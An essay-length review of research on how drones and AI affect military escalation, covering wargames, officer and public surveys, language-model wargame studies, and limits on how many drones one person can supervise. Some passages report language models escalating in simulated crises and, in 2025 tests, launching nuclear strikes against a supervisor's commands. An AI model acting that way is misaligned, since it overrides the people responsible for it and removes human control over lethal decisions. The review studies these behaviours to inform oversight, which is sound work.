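People retaliate for instrumental and emotional reasons, and both should be weaker when the loss is a drone. Instrumental retaliation is meant to affect what happens next. A government may bomb a missile site so that it cannot fire again, or hit back to protect its reputation for resolve. Anger over a death that has already happened is an emotional reason, and it makes people want to punish the killer and accept more risk in doing so. A government can also keep quiet about a lost drone, which is much harder when the enemy has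 captured a pilot.

Lin-Greenberg expects restraint to weaken if the attacks continue and the losses start to hamper military operations, and he thinks this may happen sooner in a state with few drones. This limit on the theory matters for attritable forces.

### Seven teams and one missile

He tested the theory with wargames at MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Harvard in autumn 2017. The 28 players all had military experience, and half had worked in air defence or drone operations. He randomly assigned them to seven teams of three to five. Each team acted as a planning staff at an American air operations centre and had 30 minutes to draft a response for its commander. There was no opposing team.

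In the scenario, a fictional state called Katunia is in a territorial dispute with Dakastan, an American ally. A Katunian missile brings down an American reconnaissance aircraft over Dakastan, and the wreckage falls in Katunia. Four teams read that the aircraft was an unarmed MQ-1 Predator drone. The other three read that it was an MC-12 Liberty whose crew of four had died. Everything else was identical, so any difference in the responses should come from the aircraft or chance.

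None of the four teams that lost a drone recommended a military strike. One moved later flights away from the border and asked diplomats to condemn Katunia. Another threatened sanctions, planned fighter escorts for its drones and warned that it would use force next time. A third chose a formal protest, a higher state of alert and another reconnaissance flight, and the fourth staged a show of force. According to Lin-Greenberg's *Remote Controlled Restraint* (2019), the dissertation behind the article, one of these teams first agreed to destroy the missile site, then decided against it for fear of escalation.

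All three teams that lost a crew planned to use force. One planned to hit a single missile launcher from Dakastan's airspace. Another planned to hit military hangars, where it expected few casualties, and also sent troops to recover the bodies. The third sent troops too, but planned to attack only Katunian forces that got in their way.

The players' conversations fit the emotional half of the theory well. Players who had lost a Predator joked about where to bury the survivors, and one called the drone "a mostly disposable asset". An Army colonel whose team had lost a crew said that "the gloves are off".

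The games gave less support to the instrumental half of the argument. Lin-Greenberg had predicted that players would worry less about America's reputation after losing a drone, but players on three of the four drone teams worried that doing nothing would look weak. These players differed from the other teams mainly in thinking that a protest or a show of force would be enough. Some of their precautions also carried risks, since a fighter escort puts pilots back within range of the missiles.

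Lin-Greenberg (2019) acknowledges in *Game of Drones* that seven games are too few for statistical analysis. If the type of aircraft made no difference and three teams were going to plan strikes anyway, random assignment would give crewed aircraft to exactly those three one time in 35. But one of the three planned to attack only forces that obstructed its recovery mission, which was arguably not retaliation. If only the other two count, chance alone would give both of them crewed aircraft one time in seven.

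### When the pilot survives

The wargames compared the loss of a machine with the loss of a machine and four people, so they could not show whether the deaths alone made the difference. Lin-Greenberg therefore ran a survey experiment in which the pilot sometimes survived. The 158 American officers in the published version responded more mildly, on average, to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot lived.

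The dissertation gives detailed answers from an earlier sample of 78 officers. They read that a rival had shot down either a Global Hawk drone or a crewed U-2 in international airspace. They chose among five responses, which Lin-Greenberg scored from 1 to 5: no action, a diplomatic protest, economic sanctions, a show of force, and a limited airstrike on the missile site.

| Loss described | Officers | Average score | Chose a show of force or an airstrike | Chose an airstrike |
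|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone | 19 | 3.11 | 37% | 21% |
| Crewed aircraft, pilot rescued | 19 | 3.68 | 53% | 32% |
| Crewed aircraft, pilot captured | 19 | 3.74 | 68% | 26% |
| Crewed aircraft, pilot killed | 21 | 4.24 | 81% | 57% |

The dissertation lists the average for a rescued pilot as 3.87, but the officers' answers average 3.68. The difference between losing a drone and losing a pilot is large, but with about 20 officers in each group, the smaller difference between losing a drone and having a pilot rescued could be due to chance.

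A parallel experiment with 1,609 members of the American public gives firmer evidence on that point. When the rival was militarily strong, the average score was 2.50 for the loss of a drone, 3.18 for a pilot who was rescued and 3.48 for a pilot who died. People apparently take an attack more seriously when it could have killed somebody.

Even so, four of the 19 officers who read about a lost drone wanted an airstrike, and the average response is a poor guide to a crisis in which one of those four is in command.

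### Readier to launch and to shoot

The same research found that drones make people bolder at earlier stages. Lin-Greenberg asked the 78 officers whether to attack a rogue state's chemical weapons plant, and told them all that the mission had a moderate chance of success. Sixty-three per cent would launch it with drones, 31 per cent with crewed bombers and 8 per cent with ground troops. Among 303 members of the American public, the type of force made no significant difference. In another experiment, the public was more willing to support a crewed mission likely to succeed than a drone mission likely to fail.

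Officers were also much more willing to shoot down someone else's drone than a crewed aircraft. When an armed aircraft approached a coalition base and ignored radio calls, 51 per cent would shoot it down if it was a drone and 10 per cent if it had a pilot on board. Lin-Greenberg thinks people expect a rival to react to the loss of a drone with the same restraint they would show themselves.

His wargame teams also played this scenario, and their discussions reveal another reason. Players facing a crewed jet looked for innocent explanations, such as a lost pilot, a broken radio or an attempt to defect, while players facing a drone on the same course were quicker to assume hostile intent. One team went straight from interception to shooting at the drone, because a fighter pilot pointed out that nobody was aboard to see warning shots. A drone that strays because of jamming or a software fault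 may therefore get less benefit of the doubt than a lost pilot, although it is at least as likely to be there by accident.

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, had found a similar pattern in 2016. Its *Drone Proliferation and the Use of Force* describes an experiment with 259 members of the American public, 263 members of the Indian public and 656 people with a professional or personal interest in security, most of them American. All of them imagined a territorial dispute, and half answered questions about drones while the other half answered questions about crewed aircraft. They said whether they approved of sending aircraft into the disputed area, shooting down the other side's aircraft, and responding to a loss by shooting down the next enemy aircraft to appear, crewed or not.

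AFCEA's *Drone Use Influences Choice to Start or Escalate Conflicts* gives a second set of percentages, which probably describes the expert group.

| Approved of | US public: drone | US public: crewed | Probably experts: drone | Probably experts: crewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending aircraft | 52% | probably 10% | 70% | 38% |
| Shooting down the other side's aircraft | 72% | 45% | 71% | 58% |
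| Escalating after a loss | 23% | 64% | 23% | 67% |

One figure in the table is uncertain. CNAS writes that the American public's support for sending aircraft fell "by 10 percent" when the aircraft were crewed, but it also calls the 27-point gap on shooting them down "much smaller". A fall to 10 per cent fits that remark better, because a 27-point gap is larger than a 10-point fall.

Restraint over a lost drone may not be universal. Indians were much more willing than Americans to escalate over one, and the differences between their answers on drones and on crewed aircraft, for both shooting and escalating, were not statistically significant. CNAS suggests that the long dispute with Pakistan over Kashmir has accustomed Indians to such incidents. Across the samples, people who had served in the armed forces were also more willing than others to escalate over a drone. An American officer who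 shoots down a drone expecting its owner to do little would cause inadvertent escalation if the owner reacted as many of the Indian respondents would.

### More incidents, each less dangerous

In *The Remote Revolution*, Lin-Greenberg (2025) adds histories of American and Israeli drone operations to the wargames and surveys. He also proposes that drones may calm a crisis because they collect intelligence that can help avert a fight, and because a drone attack is less of an affront to the target's honour. MIT News' *How drones are altering contemporary warfare* reports his view that drones add new rungs to the escalation ladder, the series of steps from a diplomatic protest to full-scale war. A government that once had to choose between a protest and sending a pilot can now send a drone. He thinks that if the U-2 the Soviet Union shot down in 1960 had been a drone, the superpower summit that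 collapsed afterwards would very likely have continued.

In *The Remote Revolution*, an account of a talk he gave in Boston, Vercesi (2026) describes a "moral hazard effect" in which leaders start more confrontations because drones reduce what they risk in each one. He expects these confrontations to be milder, but he does not claim that drones prevent war. The total danger also depends on how many confrontations there are.

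Suppose, with invented numbers, that two rivals have five incidents a year involving crewed aircraft, each with a 4 per cent chance of escalating. Drones then replace the crewed aircraft, and the risk per incident falls to 1 per cent, but the number of incidents rises to 40 a year.

5 × 0.04 = 0.2 expected escalations a year

40 × 0.01 = 0.4 expected escalations a year

Each drone incident is a quarter as likely to escalate, yet the expected number of escalations doubles. If the incidents are independent, the chance of at least one escalation in a year rises from 18 to 33 per cent. With 20 drone incidents, the expected number would be the same as with crewed aircraft. If drones only took over the five existing flights, it would fall to 0.05. The overall risk therefore depends largely on whether governments use drones to replace crewed aircraft or for flights they would not otherwise have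 made. Constant surveillance of the kind Mahnken and colleagues propose would add many flights.

Lin-Greenberg's surveys allow a rough comparison of these effects. Officers were about twice as likely to launch a mission with drones as with bombers, and five times as likely to shoot down a drone as a crewed jet. They were only 0.37 times as likely to want an airstrike after losing a drone as after losing a pilot. Multiplying these three ratios gives nearly four times as many retaliatory airstrikes in a world with drones as in one without. This is not a forecast, because the questions described different missions and the share of officers who favour an action is not the probability that a government takes it. But in these surveys, the officers' restraint after losing a drone was too weak to offset their greater willingness to launch drones and shoot them down.

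The calculation also makes the doubtful assumption that the fortieth shootdown is no more dangerous than the first. One wargame team had already threatened to use force if Katunia fired again, and the game ended before anyone had to decide whether to carry out the threat.

### Would voters object?

Public opinion might also discourage governments from letting drones choose their own targets. Polls once suggested strong resistance. In 2018, 61 per cent of people across 26 countries opposed using lethal autonomous weapons in war and 22 per cent supported it, according to Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*. Opposition was 52 per cent in the United States and 60 per cent in China.

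A newer survey found more tolerance. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, asked 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Taiwan and the United States, how appropriate they found six military uses of AI. People in every country gave the lowest rating to a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention, but its average fell below the midpoint only in the United Kingdom, where it was 3.89 on a scale from 1 to 7. Support for military AI in general was higher in China and Taiwan than in the European countries.

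The two surveys asked different questions, so they do not prove that opinion has shifted. Ipsos asked about weapons that select and attack targets in war, while Jungherr and colleagues described a defensive system, which sounds less threatening. But a Taiwanese minister could truthfully describe a shore full of autonomous boats as defensive, so the milder wording may be more relevant to the Taiwan Strait.

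Moral objections to lethal autonomy were almost unrelated to people's views of military AI as a whole, but they predicted opposition to the fully autonomous system. The best predictor of support was the belief that AI benefits society. People who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more supportive of its military use, perhaps because they feared that rivals would have it. The survey measured attitudes only once, so it cannot establish what caused them.

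In *Mind over Metal*, Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues varied what people in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China read about an autonomous weapon. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* reports that information about targeting risks affected support similarly in all four countries. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference.

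If support depends on how well people expect the weapons to work, a widely reported massacre of civilians could turn public opinion against them. But public opinion would then act as a restraint only after the accident. Voters are unlikely to hear beforehand about the choices that matter most, such as what a boat does when it loses its radio link.

### From one Predator to a thousand drones

Lin-Greenberg's results apply most directly to an American staff that has lost one unarmed, remotely piloted aircraft. Nearly all of those conditions would be different in the Taiwan Strait. He recommends repeating the games with foreign players and civilian officials. A president has to consider voters and allies as well as missile sites, and might be more or less cautious than a planning staff. There is no comparable evidence on how Chinese officers would react to losing a drone, or to an American decision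 to shoot one down.

Losing a swarm might produce a different reaction from losing the single Predator in the wargame, even if the swarm cost less. A hundred drones at the average price in Taiwan's June plan would cost about $3.1 million, while the Predator cost just over $4 million. But if those drones were guarding the beaches, destroying them would clear the way for a landing, and their owner would have a strong military reason to strike back at once. The Predator teams could hold back partly because losing one reconnaissance aircraft hardly weakened the American force.

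The experiments are least informative about a drone that kills people. The lost drone harmed no one in any of the shootdown scenarios, and no software decided to fire. An autonomous boat could mistakenly sink a neighbour's coastguard cutter and kill the 30 sailors aboard without its owner losing anything. Lin-Greenberg's theory suggests that those deaths would make the neighbour angry and readier to take risks. The closest comparison in his survey may therefore be the officers who read that a pilot had died, 81 per cent of whom wanted a military response.

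The neighbour might be more forgiving if it believed a machine had made the mistake, or it might be angrier because nobody had checked the target. Researchers could test this with Lin-Greenberg's method by telling some teams that a crewed patrol boat had sunk the cutter in error and others that an autonomous boat had. The teams would also need to hear the owner's explanation and decide whether to believe it.

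## Wargames in which machines share the decisions

In Lin-Greenberg's wargames, people made every decision about how to respond to the loss of a drone. In other wargames, players hand some of those decisions to machines, or software plays the role of a whole government.

### A blockade by one destroyer

RAND ran an early game of this kind for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). The game was set in a future East Asia where China dominated and the United States, Japan and South Korea tried to balance against it. All of them had autonomous systems. The lead author, Yuna Wong, explains in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that the researchers wanted to know whether decisions at machine speed would also lead to escalation at machine speed.

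China entrusted many battlefield decisions to AI and had a central advisory system called Laoshi, but its forces in the field still consisted mostly of people. Japan and the United States did the reverse, leaving decisions to people and sending mostly machines. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese foundation, describes the sequence of moves:

1. China declares that it will impose its will on the region. The United States launches a cyberattack that cuts a Chinese aircraft carrier off from Laoshi. This has little effect, because the carrier is not modern enough to depend on the system.
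2. Japan and the United States hold a large exercise around the Senkaku Islands and switch their warships' missile defences to fully autonomous operation. China watches and does nothing.
3. On instructions from its AI, China sends a single destroyer to blockade a single Japanese port. The Americans cannot see the point of this, and the blockade fails.
4. China begins unrestricted submarine warfare and uses AI and ship-launched drones to keep Japanese civilian ships in port. An uncrewed Japanese cargo ship sinks.
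5. Japan and the United States send forces to hunt the submarines, and China shoots down their uncrewed aircraft. They decide that this is unacceptable and sink a crewed Chinese submarine, which causes the first deaths of the game.
6. China fires missiles at the fleet around the Senkakus. After some damage and casualties, the fleet withdraws out of range, and China declares victory.

The game stopped there, but the American side said that it would have considered attacking China's carriers next.

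RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation, and Wong recalls that the machines "escalated in ways that humans didn't expect and couldn't manage". The turning point seems to have been the attack on the uncrewed aircraft. China may have thought the attack low-risk because it killed nobody, but its opponents responded by killing a submarine's crew. This escalation was inadvertent, but it seems to have come more from a disagreement about how serious it is to attack an uncrewed aircraft than from fighting too fast for people to follow. Japan and the United States had time to watch a blockade fail, organise a submarine hunt and then decide that China had gone too far, time they would not have had in a flash war.

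The players had tolerated the loss of the cargo ship, so their later response fits Lin-Greenberg's expectation that restraint over lost machines weakens as losses mount. Wong's team had wondered beforehand whether robots might destroy one another without anybody caring, but the first deaths "really raised the temperature", and the game was different afterwards.

The game does not independently confirm the theory that machine speed is dangerous, because Burgess Laird, who made that argument about a war between NATO and Russia, also co-wrote the RAND report.

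### Who decides and who can die

RAND compared forces by whether people or machines make most of the decisions, and by whether people or machines make up most of the force in the field. It judged escalation least likely when people direct machines, roughly as Japan and the United States did in the wargame, and most likely when machines direct people, as in China's force. The same reasoning suggests what to expect from the other two combinations in the table.

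| Who decides | Who is in the field | Escalation | Signals and de-escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Mostly machines | Less likely, and mistakes cost less | Officers can recognise a pause, and losses create little pressure to retaliate, but sending machines may show less commitment |
| Machines | Mostly people | Very likely, and mistakes cost more | Software may miss an offer to stop, and each exchange can kill people |
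| People | Mostly people | A familiar crisis: slower, but deadly once shooting starts | Troops show commitment, and their deaths make it harder to back down |
| Machines | Mostly machines | Fast, but the first losses are only equipment | The other side cannot tell whether a person intended a move |

A rival's forces matter as much as one's own in this comparison. Japan and the United States had the safest combination but still killed a crew when they chose to sink a crewed submarine. Two governments that both relied on uncrewed vessels could sink each other's vessels for longer before anyone died.

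RAND's findings on signalling are mixed. Crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones, but replacing crews with machines may not look like a weaker commitment. Players also changed their weapons' autonomy settings to show resolve, as Sacks suggests governments could. China's indifference to the autonomous missile defences counts against this idea, although such defences threaten only a side that fires missiles. Announcing that armed boats were now autonomous might have worried China more.

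Human decision-making also had a military disadvantage. Japan and the United States limited the risk of escalation by leaving decisions to people and sending machines, but this let China choose when each escalation happened. Advocates of human control need to address this problem, even though the evidence comes from one group of players. A different Chinese team might have rejected the advice to blockade one port, which would have changed the rest of the game.

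A later game came closer to a contest between massed drones. Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* (2024) describes a game set in a South China Sea crisis, in which the United States sends a carrier group to support the Philippines and both it and China deploy large numbers of uncrewed aircraft, boats and small submarines. The participants concluded that the United States should adopt safety rules for its own uncrewed craft even if China refused to follow them. The organiser, Tom Shugart, had designed the game to examine a set of such proposals, so the result is better evidence of their appeal to American experts than of how a fight would begin.

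### Players who kept a human in the loop

The Hoover Institution at Stanford University has used a series of games to study how people set limits on AI-enabled weapons. In one version, 107 national-security experts in 21 teams advised the American president during a crisis near Taiwan, where a carrier group faced many small Chinese militia vessels. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) reports that the researchers randomly varied what each team read about a new weapon's accuracy and its crew's training. Neither had a statistically clear effect on the teams' choices, although there were signs that accuracy mattered.

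A sample of 21 teams could easily have been too small to reveal a moderate effect. But if experts do set similar rules for reliable and unreliable weapons, better test results will do little to improve human control.

In *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, Keating (2026) describes playing a more recent version in autumn 2025. Congressional and policy staff in Washington played China's most senior officers. Their naval commander asked to switch on an AI hub that could coordinate the defences of every ship in the region and had reached 95 per cent accuracy in tests. Keating's group switched it on but required a human order before it fired. Every other group also kept a human in the loop, however dangerous the crisis became, but the hub then malfunctioned and killed Americans anyway.

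The malfunction was scripted, so the game doesn't show how often a human order would fail to prevent such an accident. The players' caution is more informative, but they were Americans imagining how Chinese generals would behave, with no real missiles approaching. RAND's players had been willing to make missile defences fully autonomous, possibly because shooting down a missile seems much less serious than firing on a ship.

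### Knowing or guessing about a rival's AI

*Algorithmic Stability*, a CSIS study, tested whether knowledge of a rival's AI affects escalation. In early 2023, CSIS ran two tabletop exercises with 29 players, each with at least ten years' experience in national security. They played Green State, a nuclear power protecting its ally, Orange State, against Purple State, another nuclear power. The players did not know that Purple's moves followed a script that escalated in every round.

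The researchers randomly assigned players to two groups. Both read the same account of the crisis and the military balance, but one group knew how extensive Purple's AI was compared with Green's, while the other knew only that Purple had some AI. In the first round, players chose three responses from 24 diplomatic, informational, military and economic options. In the second, Purple attacked an airfield and a naval base in Orange, killing about 20 Orange troops and four Green advisers. In the third, Purple struck military targets across both countries, including Green's early-warning radars, and threatened to use nuclear weapons.

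Knowing what Purple's AI could do made no statistically significant difference to how severely players first responded, which parts of Purple's military network they wanted to attack, or how high they judged the nuclear risk to be. In the third round, however, players without this knowledge chose harder conventional strikes. They argued that a strong blow would make up for what they didn't know and might end the fighting sooner. The better-informed group preferred limited strikes that left Purple a way out.

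The experiment is too narrow to support CSIS's conclusion that AI is as likely to stabilise a crisis as to destabilise it. Purple had AI in both groups, so there was no comparison with a rival that had none. The sample was also small. If 30 per cent of one group and 60 per cent of the other would choose a severe response, a standard test with 14 or 15 players in each group would miss that difference more often than not. The single significant result could also be due to chance. CSIS reports at least six comparisons, and if they were independent and AI knowledge had no effect, the chance that at least one would look significant is about 26 per cent.

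In the discussions, players said they feared that Purple's automated warning systems might misread additional surveillance flights as preparation for an attack, but they sent the flights anyway because they wanted the information. This is a practical difficulty for deterrence by detection. Some also worried that if they attacked Purple's communications, its software would base its advice on old data. The same jamming that disconnects a swarm from its operators could therefore also make the enemy's headquarters less reliable.

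### Language models as commanders

Since 2024, researchers have also let language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, play national leaders. The software that steers a drone or picks out a ship in a radar image is usually a different kind of system, so these results apply to planning and advice, not to what an explosive boat will do when it loses its radio link. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) similarly distinguishes software for managing a battle from models that advise on strategy.

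Commanders already receive advice of this kind. Keating notes that the general commanding American forces in South Korea has described regularly consulting ChatGPT about command decisions, and that the American military used the model Claude in its bombing campaign in Iran.

The best-known early experiment is by Rivera and colleagues (2024). In each game, one model played all eight invented countries, choosing over 14 simulated days from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models from three starting points: a neutral situation, an invasion and a cyberattack. Elbaum and Panter report that every model escalated at first, none reduced tensions during a game, and the timing of escalation followed no predictable pattern. GPT-4-Base performed worst, and was the only model without further training on human ratings of its answers.

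Every model escalated, but *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that peaceful actions outnumbered escalatory ones and that violent or nuclear actions were rare outliers in most of the models. It also describes 2025 tests of 12 newer models, in which models launched nuclear strikes in violation of a supervisor's commands. Such disobedience is more worrying for human control than bad advice.

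### Making a model less aggressive

Elbaum and Panter tried to reduce escalation with two methods that any staff officer could use. They repeated the neutral version of Rivera's game with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, which they expected to be hard to restrain. One method was to lower the model's temperature, which controls how random its output is, and the other was to add a short passage to its instructions. They ran ten games for each method and scored each country's actions for escalation, from −2 for a step towards peace to 60 for a nuclear attack.

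| Change | Average score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1.0) | 6.37 | – |
| About 50 words of advice on how escalation works | about 5.9 | 8% |
| Instruction to reflect on balancing aims and risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Instruction to reflect on de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

Making the model write down a plan to avoid escalation had a far greater effect than telling it about escalation. The de-escalation instruction also cut violent actions by more than 80 per cent and eliminated nuclear ones, of which there had been about six across the ten unmodified games. But with only ten games free of nuclear attacks, the true rate could still be up to about a quarter of games, at 95 per cent confidence.

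Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict these models in national security are premature. Their results show that some of the escalation comes from how people set up and instruct a model. But an officer who wants aggressive options can also instruct a model to be more aggressive. The researchers also did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims, so a model that surrendered every time would score very well.

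That omission matters because deterrence sometimes requires a threat. In the National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024), an AI and a team of people each played the US National Security Council in a Taiwan crisis. The people decided not to use force to defend Kinmen and Matsu, two island groups close to the Chinese coast, but they sent escorts to run a Chinese blockade and told China that its attack on an American satellite was an act of war. China backed down. Against the AI, which acted more cautiously, China invaded Taiwan. The institute attributes the different outcomes to the players' choices, but this was a single comparison, so luck could easily have played a part.

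### Games with newer models

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announced intention. Each model played a side 14 times. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 12 of those 14, Gemini in 11 and GPT-5.2 in 9. All-out nuclear war was rare. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession or surrender, even when it was losing.

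GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in one of its six games without a deadline and in all eight with one. Payne cautions that the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so the deadline may not fully explain the difference. If it does, a model like this advising commanders would add to the pressure on them to launch before jamming cuts their links.

Payne's game also included random accidents that replaced a chosen action with a more extreme one, and only the side that suffered the accident knew what had happened. Such accidents are much more dangerous when a player has already escalated far. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars began when an accident replaced a less extreme choice, which was a final nuclear warning in one case and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other.

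In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked models single questions and got very different results. They gave eight models 76 crisis scenarios, with different countries in the leading role, and asked every question five times. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of its answers, but nuclear threats were more common, at 8 to 22 per cent. Models chose a nuclear threat or attack 31 per cent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States, which may partly reflect real differences in nuclear doctrine.

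The answers were also inconsistent. All five agreed for only 43 per cent of the crisis questions, and for 24 per cent a model recommended a nuclear option on some attempts and a non-nuclear one on others. An officer who asked only once would not notice this. Jensen and colleagues used a temperature of 1, the setting at which Elbaum and Panter's model varied most, so a lower setting might give more consistent advice. That advice would not necessarily be more restrained, since Gemini, the most consistent model, also recommended nuclear use most often.

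Jensen and colleagues cite evidence that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) investigates this effect.

Researchers disagree about why the models escalate. One explanation is that the models' training text contains much more about coercion and nuclear strategy than about de-escalation. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, suspect the rules of the games instead. They let two AI players in a border dispute set their own aims and describe their moves freely, and the players found ways to avoid war, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the game turned nuclear.

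League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and say that this cannot settle the matter. If their explanation is right, it would account for much of the gap between Payne's results and those of Jensen and colleagues, because Payne's models were trying to win a contest while the others were answering an isolated question. It would also put more responsibility on the officers who write the instructions. League and Dawson estimate that a few hundred games with one model, varying the aims and the format of the moves, would distinguish between the explanations.

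### One game, 21 teams and 380,000 answers

RAND's single wargame was good for producing ideas its designers might not have thought of, such as a machine-directed blockade that the other side could not interpret. It could not show that the machines caused the war, because nobody played the same crisis without them.

Repeated games allow that comparison, as Lin-Greenberg's did for crewed and uncrewed aircraft, but they need many players. If machine decisions raised the share of games ending in war from 30 to 50 per cent, researchers would need about 90 games with machine decisions and 90 without for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Even Hoover's 107 experts formed only 21 teams.

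Simulated players are much cheaper than human ones, and Jensen and colleagues collected about 380,000 answers from them. Repeated runs measure a model's habits precisely but cannot show whether a general would behave the same way. In another of League and Dawson's games, set in the Napoleonic Wars, France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened before. The model seemed to be reproducing history instead of responding to the game. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* similarly argues that abstract contests between models reveal little about real escalation. It favours detailed scenarios that draw on military doctrine and games with human players.

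Lamparth and colleagues made the most direct check by giving the Hoover scenario to two older models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-3.5 chose 13 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, and GPT-4 matched the experts on 8. Both models were more willing to escalate in the first half of the game, and GPT-3.5 was more inclined than the experts to let the AI weapon fire automatically. When the models simulated a team's discussion, the simulated advisers hardly ever disagreed, and describing them all as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change their actions. Such a staff is a poor substitute for real officers, who might talk one another out of a bad idea.

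Newer models may imitate people better, but the studies by Payne, by Jensen and colleagues, and by Elbaum and Panter all tested models without a human commander, whereas armed forces mostly intend to use them as advisers. An officer might dismiss a reckless recommendation, or accept it because it came quickly and sounded confident, and there was no time to ask the model the same question again.

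## Tests of how many machines a person can supervise

The players in Keating's game insisted on a human order before the AI hub could fire. That order is a safeguard only if the person giving it can judge each case, which gets harder as the number of machines grows.

To judge an attack, a supervisor needs information about the target and its surroundings, time to consider it, an understanding of how the software fails, authority to refuse, and a working link to the weapon. If any one of these is missing, the supervisor may have formal authority but no real control. In the invented strait, an officer with a clear picture of a ferry cannot stop an attack on it if the radio is dead, and an officer with 200 alerts may never open the picture even if the radio works perfectly.

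Understanding is probably the easiest to overlook. ARI, an American advocacy group on AI policy, gives an example in an April 2026 paper. The image-recognition part of Maven had been trained mainly on pictures from the war in Afghanistan, and it was of little use in Ukraine in 2022 until its developers added satellite images of that country. A supervisor who didn't know where the training pictures came from would have had no particular reason to doubt the results.

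### The fan-out formula

Engineers call the number of machines that one person can run effectively "fan-out". In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich derive it from neglect time, which is how long a machine can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time, which is how long a person then needs to deal with the machine.

Machines per operator = 1 + neglect time ÷ interaction time

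If each drone runs for 9.5 minutes between 30-second decisions, one person can handle 1 + 9.5 ÷ 0.5 = 20 drones. If each decision takes two minutes of the same ten-minute cycle, the number falls to 1 + 8 ÷ 2 = 5. Better autonomy lets a drone run longer between decisions, but the time each decision takes depends mostly on how hard it is.

A force with a high fan-out is not necessarily useful. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a slower robot has a longer neglect time because it takes longer to reach its next problem. By the same logic, drones that did nothing but circle over the sea would have a very high fan-out.

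The formula also assumes that the drones' requests never overlap. With 20 drones, the operator in the first example is busy every second, so each request has to arrive just as the previous one ends. If the gaps between requests and the lengths of the decisions vary randomly around the same averages, a standard queueing model gives an average wait of about 93 seconds before the operator starts on a request with 20 drones, and about 39 seconds with 14. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which performance dropped markedly once operators were busy more than 70 per cent of the time, which also suggests a limit of about 14 drones for this operator.

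In an attack, the requests would arrive together rather than at random times. If an invasion fleet came over the horizon, all 20 drones would request a decision within the same minute. At 30 seconds per decision, the last drone would wait nine and a half minutes, long enough for a one-way drone to fly 28 kilometres. At two minutes per decision, the wait would be 38 minutes.

Cummings and Mitchell added waiting to the formula by putting it alongside interaction time:

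Machines per operator = 1 + neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time)

Cummings and Mitchell counted the time a machine waits because the operator is busy with another one, and the time it waits because the operator has not noticed that it needs help. To measure both, they had 12 people each supervise four simulated drones attacking air defences. Unnoticed problems caused an average of 264 seconds of waiting, compared with 35 seconds when the operator was busy with another drone. Including this waiting cut the estimate of how many drones one person could supervise by 36 to 67 per cent, depending on how much the software helped. If the same cuts applied to the first example, the operator could handle 6 to 12 drones instead of 20. The percentages are rough because only three people tested each version of the software, and Cummings and Mitchell regard even the lower figures as upper limits.

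People also misjudge how long they can leave a machine alone. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the time a robot can manage by itself from the time its operator thinks it can. It found that the two most common fan-out models overestimate how many robots a person can manage, and that the error grows with the gap between the two times. For example, if drones can manage alone for ten minutes, an operator who checks each one every five minutes can handle 10 instead of 20, while an operator who waits 15 minutes leaves each drone in trouble for five.

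### One commander and a hundred robots

Field trials have produced much larger numbers. The best-known come from OFFSET, a programme of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA that tested swarms at army training sites built to look like towns. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) answer with an emphatic yes. Their team's swarm at Fort Campbell in November 2021 included up to 139 small aircraft and 44 ground robots, and up to 100 simulated vehicles.

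The commander wore a virtual-reality headset and looked down on a three-dimensional model of the town. Most orders went to groups of robots. The commander might select a building and order a search, and software would choose nearby robots with suitable cameras, plan their routes and replace those with low batteries. The team also prepared plans that could launch dozens of vehicles with one command. The robots had to gather clues, find a high-value target and secure it, while simulated enemies and bombs put many of them out of action.

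The researchers measured workload from the commander's heart rate, breathing, posture and speech, and from the noise in the room. An algorithm combined these into a score every five seconds, and a score of 60 or more counted as overload. Of 12,181 usable scores, 377 reached that level, equivalent to about half an hour in 17 hours of supervision. This is 3.1 per cent of the scores, although the paper gives 3.2.

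Some periods were much harder than the average. When important visitors came to watch, the commander spent 35 minutes trying to keep as many vehicles moving as possible, and 16.2 per cent of the scores showed overload. The longest unbroken overload lasted four minutes and 15 seconds and came the next day, when the swarm was barely operating. The radio network kept failing, and the commander was trying to issue orders that did not get through. Later in the same shift, drones began falling in high winds while the commander had no data from them and colleagues were asking for them to be recalled.

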